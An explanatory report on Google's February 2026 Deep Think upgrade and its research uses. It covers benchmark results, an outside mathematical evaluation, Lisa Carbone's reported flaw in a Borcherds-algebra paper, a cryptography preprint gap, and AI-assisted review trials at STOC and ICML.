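# Scientific research uses Google presented with the February 2026 upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think

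## What Google released and how Deep Think works

Gemini is Google's family of large language models, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots. Deep Think is a mode of Gemini that spends much more computation on a question before answering. It is slow, and Google intends it for hard problems in mathematics, science and engineering. A version based on Gemini 2.5 came out in 2025, and one based on Gemini 3 followed that December. On 12 February 2026 Google released a major upgrade of the Gemini 3 version and presented examples of work by early testers, the people and laboratories that used it before or at its release.

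Subscribers to Google AI Ultra, the company's top subscription, could use the upgrade in the Gemini app from the first day. Google also opened the mode for the first time to selected researchers, engineers and businesses through the Gemini API, which lets other software send questions to the model and receive answers, according to its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Anyone else who wanted API access had to apply. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that applications went through an early access programme on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, gives a US starting price for Ultra of $100 a month as of November 2026.

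Google named three testers. Lisa Carbone, a mathematician at Rutgers University, used Deep Think to review a technical paper, and it found a logical flaw that peer review had missed. The Wang Lab at Duke University used it to get a recipe for growing thin films, and Anupam Pathak, who leads research and development work in Google's devices division, tried it on the design of physical components. Google also showed Deep Think turning a sketch into a file for a 3D printer, and it listed interpreting complex data and modelling physical systems in code as uses but named no tester for either. One day earlier, *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) had described two new papers in which Google's teams and outside academics applied Deep Think to open research problems.

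### From a language model to Deep Think

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so a model that starts answering immediately uses about as much on each word of a difficult proof as on each word of a greeting.

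Reasoning models get round this by writing out working before they answer. The working can run to many pages, mostly out of the user's sight, and can include calculations, separate cases, contradictions and fresh starts, all of which feed into the final answer. Developers train this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens the patterns that led to good solutions. Long working uses a lot of inference-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training.

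Deep Think reasons at length and also explores several hypotheses at the same time, a method called parallel reasoning. Google attributed the December 2025 version's scores to this method. Given a conjecture, for example, the system might attempt a proof by induction in one line of reasoning while looking for a counterexample in another. It then draws on these lines to produce one answer.

Trying several lines of working can raise the chance that at least one is correct. Suppose each line reaches the right answer with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* lines succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 0.89 when *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 10. This only helps if the correct line can be identified, which is easy when a short computation can check the answer but hard when the candidates are long proofs in prose. The independence assumption is also optimistic,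 because all the lines come from the same model and may share a mistake, in which case ten lines are little more useful than one.

Google has published only an outline of the method. Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5* names parallel thinking and reinforcement learning as the techniques behind the 2025 version. The Decoder reported from that version's model card, the technical summary a developer issues with a model, that it has a sparse mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many specialised parts. The card also gives limits of one million tokens for input and 192,000 for output. Google lists the chips and software it used for training, but it has not published how many lines of reasoning Deep Think runs, whether they exchange results, how the system chooses among them or merges them, or how much computation it uses for a question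 in the app. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the method and have to judge it by its results.

### What more computation buys

The most direct evidence comes from two graphs that Luong and Mirrokni published. The first shows scores on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. The problems require full proofs, which human experts graded. The score of the January 2026 version of Deep Think rose steadily to about 90% as Google increased the inference-time compute. At the same level of compute, this version also scored higher than the July 2025 version, which had reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad itself.

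The graph's horizontal axis is logarithmic, so a steady climb means that each further gain of a given size requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. Luong and Mirrokni do not say how much the top setting costs or how long users would wait for it, and they do not compare it with what a subscriber gets in the app.

The second graph covers doctoral-level exercises from FutureMath Basic, an internal Google test. The score started at zero, jumped to an early peak of 30%, fluctuated, and ended at roughly 38%. Luong and Mirrokni interpret this as the same scaling law holding for harder mathematics. The score does rise with computation, but the evidence is weaker than for the Olympiad problems, because the curve is volatile and all the computation after the early peak added about eight points. Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics research agent built on Deep Think, scored roughly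 46% with less computation, so the way the work is organised evidently matters as well as the amount of computation.

### The release scores

Several of the scores Google published in February 2026 bear on science. The theory papers of the 2025 International Physics and Chemistry Olympiads test long calculations from school-level principles. Deep Think scored 87.7% in physics and 82.8% in chemistry. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) explains that these are averages over eight runs, that Gemini marked the answers against the official solutions, and that independent experts confirmed the gold-medal level. Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning with very hard questions from many academic subjects. Deep Think scored 48.4% on it without tools, compared with 41.0% for the December version. ARC-AGI-2 requires almost no knowledge. The solver sees a few examples of a visual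 pattern being transformed, infers the rule and applies it to a new case. Deep Think scored 84.6%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified this score. The December version scored 45.1%.

It is harder to establish how much of this came from Deep Think itself. Google DeepMind's model page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, compares the scores with those of the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, which got 76.3% on the physics paper and 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2. However, the upgraded mode runs on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the difference reflects both a better model and a way of using it that takes more computation. The gap also varies greatly between tests. On the six problems of the 2025 IMO, the upgraded mode scored 81.5% against 14.3%. On MMMU-Pro, which tests the understanding of images and figures along with text, the gap was half a percentage point, 81.5% against 81.0%. The upgrade appears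 to help far more with long deduction than with reading images, so it may add less to the uses that begin with a drawing or a plot.

Tools also nearly eliminated Deep Think's lead on Humanity's Last Exam over Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model from the AI company Anthropic. Without tools, Deep Think led by more than eight points. When both models could search the web and run code, Deep Think scored 53.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 53.1%. Much of Deep Think's lead therefore came from questions that Opus 4.6 could also answer by looking things up or computing them.

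### An outside test of the 2025 version

Unlike exam questions, most research questions have no official answers. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gives a closer view of how Deep Think performs when a mathematician uses it. Google commissioned the evaluation in 2025, and Epoch kept editorial control. The evaluation covers the version before Gemini 3, so its scores are out of date, but it documents kinds of error that can't be seen in an average score.

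The evaluators began with FrontierMath, Epoch's set of 350 problems. The problems range from advanced undergraduate work to early-career research and have short final answers. Deep Think solved 29% of the problems in the three lower tiers and 10% in the top tier, both records at the time. It solved five top-tier problems, including one that no other developer's models had solved. That problem's author recognised the solution as the approach he had in mind. Epoch attributed the progress mainly to wider background knowledge and more precise computation, and saw limited creativity.

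Deep Think's results on two problems from the 2024 IMO supported that reading. Epoch posed each problem ten times, and Deep Think never solved either. The first asks for the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a snail a safe path across a board with hidden monsters. Deep Think gave the correct number, three, in four of the ten trials, but its reasoning was completely incorrect each time. A test that graded only final answers would have counted those four as successes. The second problem asks for the largest possible value of a certain quantity. The correct value is two, but nine of the ten answers gave one. Calculations that treat attempts as independent leave out this kind of shared misconception. The error recurred even though Deep Think already explored several ideas in parallel for each answer.

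Subscribers also had a weaker model than the systems that reached the gold standard at the 2025 IMO. Those systems scored 83%, while the variant in the app scored 61% by Google's own measurement, the equivalent of a bronze medal. This is a reason to read the 2026 compute graphs with some care, since results from a research setting may not carry over to the product.

Epoch also asked two professional mathematicians to try Deep Think on their own work. Paata Ivanisvili tested it on eight challenging problems from his research. He found that it often identified the real bottleneck in an argument, and it summarised one of his highly technical papers well. But in six of the eight cases it cited works that did not exist or did not contain the results it attributed to them. Ivanisvili concluded that he would have to check every reference by hand, and he found the references from OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro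 substantially better. In Epoch's own trials, Deep Think used a correct formula but credited it to the wrong paper. The version in the app could search the web at the time, but this did not prevent the errors.

Dan Romik, the other mathematician, got more accurate references from Deep Think. Its survey of a famous open problem in number theory cited the literature correctly, including a recent paper he had not known about. He also asked it to find errors in a graduate textbook he had written. Many of the errors it reported were false alarms, apparently because it had misread the PDF. The real errors included inconsistent notation and a logical mistake in the commentary on a proof. An author can sort such a list quickly, but a reader who knows the material less well could easily lose more time to the false alarms than they save by learning of the real errors.

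The February 2026 version scored much higher, so it may have made these errors less often, but Google did not regard the problem as solved. Luong and Mirrokni write that limited training data still leads general models to superficial understanding and invented content in advanced subjects. They say Aletheia searches the web partly to prevent false citations.

### The name and the successors

Google announced the February model as an upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think, but the model's page now calls the same system Gemini 3.1 Deep Think. A week after the announcement, Google released an ordinary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* called it the core intelligence behind the upgrade. By 27 February, Google (2026) was listing Deep Think under Gemini 3.1 in its monthly summary of new features. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article on the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro, describes Deep Think as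 separate from that model's three reasoning levels.

Gemini 3.1 Pro remained Google's latest advanced reasoning model for most of the year, as Mehta (2026), in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*, noted in early October. Then the Gemini 4 series replaced it:

- Gemini 4 Argon opened to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced.
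- Gemini 4 Carbon, which Keverenge describes as Google's most capable model, reached Ultra subscribers on 10 November.
- Gemini 4 Neon, a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis, followed on 18 November, according to Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

Deep Think is still an option in the app, and more people can use it. Google's help page *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*, which covers the rules from October 2026, lists it for "maximum parallel reasoning" and makes it available to subscribers of the cheaper AI Pro plan as well as Ultra. Google gives no version number, so it is unclear whether Deep Think runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro or a Gemini 4 model. Either way, the uses Google presented in February involved the February model.

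### The uses and what would check them

Google documented some of these uses in much more detail than others. Two papers accompany the work on open problems, but the announcement describes Pathak's test in a single sentence. TestingCatalog reported that Google DeepMind also posted a video for the Duke films. The results would also need very different kinds of checks to confirm or refute them.

| Who | Task | What Google published | What would check the result |
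|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa Carbone, Rutgers University | Reviewing a technical mathematics paper | A paragraph | Specialists reading the disputed step, or a counterexample |
| Wang Lab, Duke University | Designing a growth recipe for thin films | A paragraph and a video | Growing the films again from the recipe and measuring them |
| Anupam Pathak, Google | Designing physical components | A sentence | Building the parts and testing them in use |
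| Google's own demonstration | Turning a sketch into a 3D-printable file | A short description | Printing the object and measuring it against the sketch |
| No named tester | Interpreting complex data and modelling physical systems in code | A clause | Comparing the output with new measurements or known solutions |
| Google's teams with outside academics | Solving open research problems | Two papers | Expert reading and peer review, or a formal proof that a computer checks |

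## The flaw Lisa Carbone found in a mathematical physics paper

Lisa Carbone, a Rutgers mathematician and early tester of Deep Think, studies infinite-dimensional Lie algebras, which describe symmetries with infinitely many independent directions, and their associated groups. Some of these algebras appear in string theory. She gave Deep Think a paper, and it found a flaw that peer review had missed. Google calls the flaw subtle and says her field offers very little training data.

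Google's announcement does not name the paper or its authors, and public sources don't make clear whether Carbone had written the paper, was refereeing it or was reading it for her own research. The announcement mentions peer review, which implies that referees had seen some version, but the paper may not have been published, since a paper can get through one round of refereeing and remain a manuscript for months. The announcement also omits the faulty step, Deep Think's explanation of it, how Carbone confirmed the explanation and whether anyone corrected the paper.

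A "logical flaw" in a paper can mean that a theorem is false, that it is true but its proof fails, or that it needs a condition the paper doesn't state. These flaws differ greatly in seriousness.

### Kac–Moody and Borcherds algebras

A Lie algebra is a vector space with a bracket [*x*, *y*], an operation that measures how far two infinitesimal symmetries are from commuting. For square matrices the bracket is *xy* − *yx*. The smallest important example is sl2, the 2×2 matrices whose diagonal entries add up to zero. Its basis consists of *e* (a single 1 in the top right corner), *f* (a single 1 in the bottom left) and *h* (1 and −1 on the diagonal). Their brackets are

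[*h*, *e*] = 2*e*,  [*h*, *f*] = −2*f*,  [*e*, *f*] = *h*.

Taking the bracket with *h* multiplies *e* by 2 and *f* by −2. Elements that *h* rescales in this way are called root vectors, and the roots give the multipliers.

A Kac–Moody algebra joins several copies of sl2. The construction starts from a square table of integers with 2s on the diagonal and zero or negative numbers elsewhere. Each row contributes a triple *e*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ, and the table's entries determine how each *h*ᵢ rescales the other triples. Further relations limit how many times one can take brackets between triples before reaching zero. Some tables give familiar finite-dimensional algebras, but most give infinite-dimensional ones.

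For the tables that interest Carbone, every root α has a squared norm (α, α), which, like squared length in relativity, can be positive, zero or negative. *Prosummability in Kac-Moody Groups* (Ali, Carbone and colleagues, 2026) defines a root as real if this number is positive and imaginary if it is zero or negative. Finite-dimensional algebras of this kind have only real roots. Infinite-dimensional Kac–Moody algebras also have imaginary roots, but their simple roots, which come directly from the rows of the table, are always real.

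In the 1980s, Richard Borcherds generalised the construction by allowing zero or negative numbers on the diagonal, so that simple roots can be imaginary as well as real. The best-known example is the Monster Lie algebra, which he used to finish proving the Monstrous Moonshine conjecture. The conjecture connects the Monster, a very large finite group of symmetries, with a function from number theory called *J*. The algebra's roots are pairs of integers (*m*, *n*) with squared norm −2*mn*. One simple root, (−1, 1), is real. The others are imaginary and have the form (1, *j*). The coefficients of *J* give the number of copies of each, which is 196,884 for *j* = 1 and more than 21 million for *j* = 2.

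### A sum that stops and a sum that does not

Mathematicians pass from a Lie algebra to a group by means of the exponential. Write ad *e* for the operation of taking the bracket with *e*. Then

exp(*u* ad *e*) = 1 + *u* ad *e* + (*u*²/2)(ad *e*)² + …

where *u* is a number. Applying this to *f* in sl2 requires only a few brackets. The first gives [*e*, *f*] = *h*, the second gives [*e*, *h*] = −2*e*, and the third gives [*e*, −2*e*] = 0. Every later term is zero as well, so

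exp(*u* ad *e*) *f* = *f* + *uh* − *u*²*e*.

The sum has three terms and the result lies in sl2. The same is true for the other elements, so exp(*u* ad *e*) is an automorphism, a symmetry of the algebra that preserves all its brackets. Automorphisms like this one generate the group.

The simplest infinite-dimensional case is the affine algebra of sl2. Apart from two extra elements that do not matter here, it consists of finite sums of terms *x*⊗*t*ⁿ, in which *x* belongs to sl2 and *n* is any integer. Brackets act on the sl2 part and add the exponents. The element *h*⊗*t* is a root vector for an imaginary root, whose squared norm is zero. Its bracket with *e* is 2*e*⊗*t*, its bracket with that is 4*e*⊗*t*², and in general

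(ad(*h*⊗*t*))ⁿ *e* = 2ⁿ *e*⊗*t*ⁿ.

The exponential of *u* ad(*h*⊗*t*) applied to *e* is the infinite sum of (2*u*)ⁿ/*n*! times *e*⊗*t*ⁿ, in which no term vanishes. The affine algebra contains only finite sums, so it has no element for the series to converge to, even though the coefficients shrink quickly, as in the ordinary exponential series.

The squared norm explains the difference. Each bracket with a root vector for α moves from a root β to β + α, and after *n* brackets the squared norm is

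(β, β) + 2*n*(β, α) + *n*²(α, α).

If α is real, the last term eventually makes this number larger than the squared norm of any root of the algebra, so β + *n*α is no longer a root and the bracket must be zero. If α is imaginary, the process need not end.

Ali and colleagues deal with this by enlarging the algebra. Their completion allows infinite sums in the positive direction, so the series above becomes a valid element. They also show that the exponentials are pro-summable, meaning the sum becomes finite when one ignores everything beyond a chosen degree. In the example, dropping *t*ᵏ and all higher powers leaves *k* terms.

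The enlargement has to be one-sided. If it also allowed infinite sums in the negative direction, the coefficient of *h* in the bracket of *e* + *e*⊗*t* + *e*⊗*t*² + … with *f* + *f*⊗*t*⁻¹ + *f*⊗*t*⁻² + … would be 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is not a number. So an argument that works for positive imaginary roots on the completed space doesn't automatically work for negative ones on the same space. Carbone, Jurisich and Murray (2023) run into this difficulty in *A Lie group analog for the Monster Lie algebra*. The group they define by generators and relations does not act on the Monster Lie algebra itself. As a first step towards an action, they use separate positive and negative completions, and they conjecture that the resulting map loses no information.

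Building the group from real roots alone to avoid the trouble would leave out nearly all of the Monster Lie algebra's structure. This approach is standard for Kac–Moody algebras, whose simple roots are all real, but for the Monster Lie algebra it would yield only the group of invertible 2×2 matrices, as Carbone and colleagues point out.

In *Symmetries of Borcherds Algebras*, Carbone (2026) shows that the triple *e*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ belonging to an imaginary simple root still spans a copy of sl2, provided the root's squared norm is negative rather than zero. Within this copy the exponential stops after three terms, as before. But on the root vector of a different imaginary simple root of the Monster Lie algebra, the repeated brackets never vanish. A proof that checks the copy of sl2 and then treats the exponential as an automorphism of the whole algebra therefore has a gap. A referee could easily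 miss it because the proof's claims about the copy are true.

This is the kind of point on which papers in the field turn. Nothing connects it with the particular flaw that Deep Think reported.

### What physicists want from these algebras

Google says Carbone studies the structures physicists need to bridge Einstein's theory of gravity and quantum mechanics. Physicists study them partly because the usual methods for turning a theory into a quantum theory run into serious trouble with general relativity, which treats gravity as the shape of space and time. A large enough symmetry could narrow the possible theories down to the right one. The most ambitious candidate is E10, an infinite-dimensional Kac–Moody algebra whose table has ten rows. In 2002 the physicists Thibault Damour, Marc Henneaux and Hermann Nicolai compared the equations of eleven-dimensional supergravity, a theory of gravity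 closely related to string theory, with the motion of a particle on an infinite-dimensional space built from E10. They found that the two matched near a singularity such as the Big Bang, as far as they could check. A complete match remains a conjecture.

E10 is directly relevant to Carbone's topic because it has many imaginary roots, and a group for it that included them would face the problem of the endless sum. Carbone and Jurisich (2026), in *A Magnus Group Construction for a Class of Borcherds Algebras*, treat a Borcherds algebra formed from the root lattice of E10 as one of their examples. They build the imaginary-root part of the group from formal power series, which allow endless sums by definition, instead of making the imaginary root vectors act in the usual way.

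Borcherds algebras have a more explicit role in string theory. Jeffrey Harvey and Gregory Moore first noticed them as symmetries of the heterotic string, a standard version of the theory, in models where most dimensions of space are curled up. Natalie Paquette, Daniel Persson and Roberto Volpato later built a family of such models with one dimension of space and one of time. The Monster Lie algebra is the symmetry of one model in this family.

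A closed string on a circle has a winding number, which counts how often it wraps around, and a momentum. Together, these two integers label a root. Carbone and Paquette (2022), in *Imaginary reflections and discrete symmetries in the heterotic Monster*, study two reflections of the roots. Reflection in the real simple root exchanges winding number and momentum. Reflection in an imaginary simple root exchanges them and also reverses both signs. Carbone and Paquette identify this second reflection with a combination of T-duality (the exchange of winding number and momentum), time reversal and mirror reflection of space.

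This work is still a long way from a working theory of quantum gravity. The heterotic models have far fewer dimensions than the real world. Other researchers have linked three-dimensional gravity theories to the Monstrous Lie algebras, the family that includes the Monster Lie algebra, but Carbone herself calls those theories conjectural. Calling these structures "required" therefore overstates physicists' need for them. An error in a paper about them would mislead other mathematicians well before it affected any physical prediction.

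### Why a reported flaw is useful even from a fallible reader

Vouching for a proof means checking every step, while an objection concerns a single step and comes with a reason. Suppose a paper claimed that exp(ad *x*) is an automorphism of the affine algebra for every root vector *x*, and a reader objected that the claim fails for *x* = *h*⊗*t* when exp(ad *x*) is applied to *e*. Anyone who knows the brackets could confirm the objection in a couple of minutes, without knowing whether it came from a professor or a language model, or how often that source is wrong. Defending the original claim would take much longer, because it covers infinitely many root vectors.

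This is why an unreliable reviewer can still save an expert time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fully checking a paper takes forty hours and a model lists ten objections that each take half an hour to settle. The expert spends five hours on them, and finding one genuine error would probably justify that even if the other nine were false alarms. The benefit is much smaller if the list is longer or each objection takes a day to settle.

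How long an expert needs to check an objection depends on its form. A counterexample is usually the quickest to check because it involves only one case. If the objection is that the authors applied a theorem without meeting its conditions, the expert compares those conditions with what the paper has established. An objection that a step "does not follow" takes the longest, because authors often omit arguments that specialists consider routine, and the expert may have to reconstruct the argument before knowing whether there is a gap.

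The expert also has to judge the reason a reviewer gives and ignore the tone. Yang Hui He, a mathematician at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, told Scientific American that o4-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had mastered "proof by intimidation" because "it says everything with so much confidence". That model is obsolete, but the warning applies to any fluent reviewer. It matters most for readers outside the specialty, who cannot test the reason and must rely mostly on the tone.

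None of this helps when the model reports no errors. Readers then have no particular statement to check, and the value of the verdict depends entirely on how often the model misses errors. One success isn't enough to estimate that rate. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* mentions another, a cryptography error that experts had missed, but two aren't enough either. Google did not disclose how many other papers testers had submitted, or whether Deep Think raised false alarms about the mathematical physics paper.

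Confirming an objection also doesn't settle how to fix the paper. In the example, the authors could restrict their claim to real roots, where it is true, or move to the completion and prove a somewhat different theorem there. If nothing later in the paper uses imaginary roots, they could delete the claim. If a model proposes the repair, the advantage described above disappears, because the repair is new proof and somebody has to check all of it.

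Two papers from late 2026 record this kind of use in neighbouring mathematics, in one respect more fully than Google did. *Convolution Algebras of Generalized Preprojective Algebras and Kac-Moody Positive Parts* (2026) declares its author's use of ChatGPT to discuss proof strategies and compute examples, among other things. This helped identify a counterexample to an earlier formulation of one theorem. Further computations led to a proposition that the author used to prove another theorem. The declaration gives the number of each result, so a reader can find the corrected theorem and check its proof.

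The second paper gives a more ordinary picture. In preparing *Finite-dimensional Lie subalgebras of the universal enveloping algebra of sl(2,C)*, Heib (2026) used a language model to look for possible errors in his proofs and judged its suggestions himself. He does not attribute any particular correction to the model, but he thanks a colleague, David Edward Bruschi, for pointing out an error in one of the proofs. Two short declarations cannot measure how good the models are, but they suggest that results vary and that at least some authors now routinely check their papers this way.

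### Carbone's own view of language models

Less than two months before Google's release, Carbone set out her views on AI in mathematics in *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI*, an essay dated 19 December 2025 (Carbone, 2025). She describes language models as pattern-matchers that reproduce the look of a proof. She writes that they invent theorems, make subtle errors in algebra and logic, and present the results with full confidence, and that a language model is "fundamentally incapable of handling verification".

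Carbone is more generous about reasoning models, among which she counts Gemini. She says they can write a short program, run it outside the language model and use the result in the answer. The computation is then as reliable as the program, but the model still writes the program by prediction, so the program may call functions that do not exist or set up the wrong problem. She also attributes Deep Think's 2025 Olympiad performance to combining symbolic deduction with reasoning in ordinary language. Google's outline of the method names parallel thinking and reinforcement learning, so the symbolic component seems to be her interpretation.

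Her remedy is to pair language models with computer algebra systems, which manipulate formulas by fixed rules, and proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a formal proof. In the affine example, a computer algebra system could work out (ad(*h*⊗*t*))ⁿ *e* for the first thousand values of *n* and find that none is zero. This would be strong evidence that the sum never ends, but a proof takes an induction over all *n*, which a proof assistant could check.

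Lean would expose the error earlier. To state in Lean that exp(ad *x*) is an automorphism, an author has to prove that the exponential makes sense for the *x* in question. An author who had overlooked the imaginary roots couldn't do this and would discover the gap. But Carbone calls writing Lean code notoriously difficult, because even small unstated assumptions have to be made explicit. A paper on Borcherds algebras also relies on much earlier theory, which someone would have to formalise first if it isn't already in Lean's library.

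Carbone also describes in the essay how she works with language models. Research on an open question can take hundreds of prompts in a single conversation, with papers and books uploaded as background, and she does not promise that this saves time. She advises against asking for a complex proof in one go. When she wrote the essay, she was using language models together with computer algebra and Lean in several projects on infinite-dimensional algebra and group theory. Models had suggested directions that had at first been overlooked or dismissed as implausible, and some of these turned out to be productive once verified. Her list of useful prompts includes finding typographical errors in a paper and judging whether its ideas come in a sensible order, but not looking for logical errors in a proof, which is the use Google reported two months later.

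The February case counts against the strongest sentence in the essay. If Deep Think found a real flaw that referees had missed, it performed part of verification, and "fundamentally incapable" no longer describes such a system well. Her practical advice holds up better, because finding one bad step is much less than certifying that all the others are correct, and a mathematician still had to decide whether the objection was right.

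### How scarce the training data is

Google's remark about training data makes the result sound more impressive, since a model should do worse on a subject it has seen little of. How much it had seen depends on the unnamed paper's topic. There are textbooks and decades of research on Kac–Moody algebras, but far less on groups for Borcherds algebras. Carbone and colleagues write that nobody before them had constructed an analogue of a reductive Lie group (the standard well-behaved type) for infinite-dimensional Borcherds algebras, although they note that Borcherds built a related group for a Lie algebra similar to the Monster Lie algebra. Carbone and her co-authors wrote a good part of the small literature on these groups.

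A thin literature also hinders a reviewer less than it hinders an author, because many flaws can be found from the paper's own definitions and stated assumptions. To see that the sum for *h*⊗*t* never ends, a reviewer needs only the brackets of sl2 and the definition of the exponential, which are both in many textbooks. A reviewer needs specialist knowledge when the flaw lies in the paper's use of other work, for instance if it misquotes a theorem or overlooks a known counterexample. Without knowing which kind of flaw Deep Think found, one cannot infer much about its knowledge of the field.

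The available measurements suggest that background knowledge matters, but only moderately. Epoch AI compared how the 2025 version of Deep Think performed on FrontierMath problems with ratings of how much background, precision and creativity each problem demanded. Performance fell as the demand for background rose, with a correlation of −0.22. The correlation was −0.24 for precision and −0.09 for creativity. The correlation for background is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation between problems. The problems had short answers, and reviewing a long proof may depend on background differently.

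ChatGPT helped to find a counterexample for *Convolution Algebras of Generalized Preprojective Algebras and Kac-Moody Positive Parts*, which shows that a language model can contribute to theorems in this area. But that paper concerns Kac–Moody algebras, where a model can draw on decades of published work. A model has much less to learn from on groups for Borcherds algebras, so we can't infer much from this example about how well it would do there.

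## How well AI review finds errors in proofs

A cryptography case from the same winter is documented in much more detail than Carbone's. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) describes how a Google model found a gap in a preprint by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev, who acknowledged the gap and helped write the account.

### The gap in the SNARG preprint

The preprint, *SNARGs for NP from LWE*, concerned succinct non-interactive arguments (SNARGs), which are very short proofs that a computation was done correctly. With a SNARG, a phone could hand a heavy calculation to a cloud server and check the answer in far less time than the calculation takes. Earlier constructions treat a hash function as perfectly random, rely on assumptions that no computation could refute, or need extremely inefficient tools. Guan and Yogev claimed a SNARG for all of NP, the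 class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. They based it only on learning with errors (LWE), the standard assumption that noisy systems of linear equations are hard to solve. Cryptographers had wanted such a result for decades.

The construction uses a probabilistically checkable proof, a long proof that a verifier can test by reading only a few places in it. From this proof and some random bits it computes a short digest, which Guan and Yogev call a shadow. Write *S*(π, *r*) for the shadow of the proof π with random bits *r*. Their definition requires that whenever two valid proofs π and π′ agree in the places the verifier reads,

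*S*(π, *r*) = *S*(π′, *r*) for every *r*.

This is perfect consistency. The construction achieves only statistical consistency, in which the two shadows match for almost every *r*.

The difference matters because a dishonest prover may be able to search for a bad value of *r*, even though a random choice would almost never hit one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* has 128 bits and the shadows differ for one value in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. That leaves 2⁸⁸ bad values, and the prover needs only one. The security proof assumed that opening a commitment (a locked-in value that the prover later reveals) fixes a unique shadow. A bad *r* breaks that assumption, which might let the prover get a false statement accepted.

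Woodruff and colleagues did not just ask the model to check the proof, because they had found that such requests tend to produce superficial reviews or invented errors. Their prompt set out five steps:

1. Write a review that covers only errors and possible improvements.
2. Criticise this review by rechecking every derivation and removing invented or insubstantial errors.
3. Write a revised review.
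4. Criticise the revision too, and make sure that it covers the whole paper, including the appendices.
5. Write the final review.

The prompt also told the model to call a proof complete only if it had verified every step, and to tag every gap or unproven assumption.

Google's researchers sent the AI review to two other cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who examined the paper independently. They confirmed that the gap was real and fatal to the security argument, but noted that the review also contained some less relevant objections. Guan and Yogev agreed about the gap and added a note about it, in red, to their preprint. According to *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, an account by the security firm zkSecurity, other cryptographers had been celebrating the paper's result, and Guan announced the bug within days, saying that she and Yogev did not know how to fix it. The revised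 paper, *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025), assumes a special kind of commitment scheme in addition to LWE.

Woodruff and colleagues write that the main theorem "does not hold", but a failed security proof only leaves the theorem unproved, and they do not describe anyone forging a SNARG. This case is still much stronger evidence than the Carbone announcement, because any cryptographer can compare the definition with the construction, and the people with the most to lose accepted the objection. But it is a single success, and zkSecurity asks how the method would do on a large sample of papers and how many false alarms it would raise. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment to find out, since Google has not released the model or the full prompt.

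### The trial at STOC 2026

Google had used the same approach on many more papers in November 2025, before the submission deadline for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Authors could send in a draft and receive an AI review, which the referees did not see. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) describes the system, which Google now calls the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT). It ran on an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Authors received a summary of their contributions, a list of possible mistakes, often tied to particular lemmas, and a list of typos. Google aimed to return the review within 24 hours, though some authors mentioned two days.

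By the end of the experiment, authors had opted in for more than 80% of the submitted papers. In a survey afterwards, 97% of respondents said the feedback was helpful, and 97% said they would use the tool again. One author reported an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages.

Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) later published more of the answers in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, along with those from a similar trial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of the 124 STOC respondents, 11.6% (about 14 people) said PAT had found an error in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, where proofs are often less central, 35.4% of 733 respondents said the same. These are the most informative numbers in the survey, since an author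 who spends over an hour repairing a proof has probably made sure that it needed repair.

The other answers mainly measure satisfaction. An author doesn't know about an error that PAT missed and may well have found the feedback helpful. False alarms were not counted either, although only 55.8% of the STOC respondents judged the feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Authors complained of misread PDFs, wrong dates and correct arguments that PAT marked as incorrect. Google says it has dealt with the PDFs and dates but is still working on the false claims of error. The two conferences produced 857 responses for more than 4,700 reviewed submissions, and authors who got something useful may have been more likely to reply.

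### Errors that are already known

To count the errors that AI review misses, Jayaram and colleagues used 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. The papers came from SPOT, a collection of papers whose mistakes led to corrections or retractions. A single pass of the ordinary Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors, and PAT, running on the same model, found 26 of them.

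PAT's advantage came from how it organised the work. It divides a paper into thematic segments, gives the harder ones more computation, examines each with access to the whole paper and merges the results. It also uses web search to catch references to theorems that do not exist. In one paper on Banach spaces (infinite-dimensional spaces with a notion of length), the single pass accepted a false claim. PAT built a counterexample to it, which invalidated the main theorem. However, the models may have seen some of the published corrections in training, and Jayaram and colleagues do not report how many wrong objections PAT raised.

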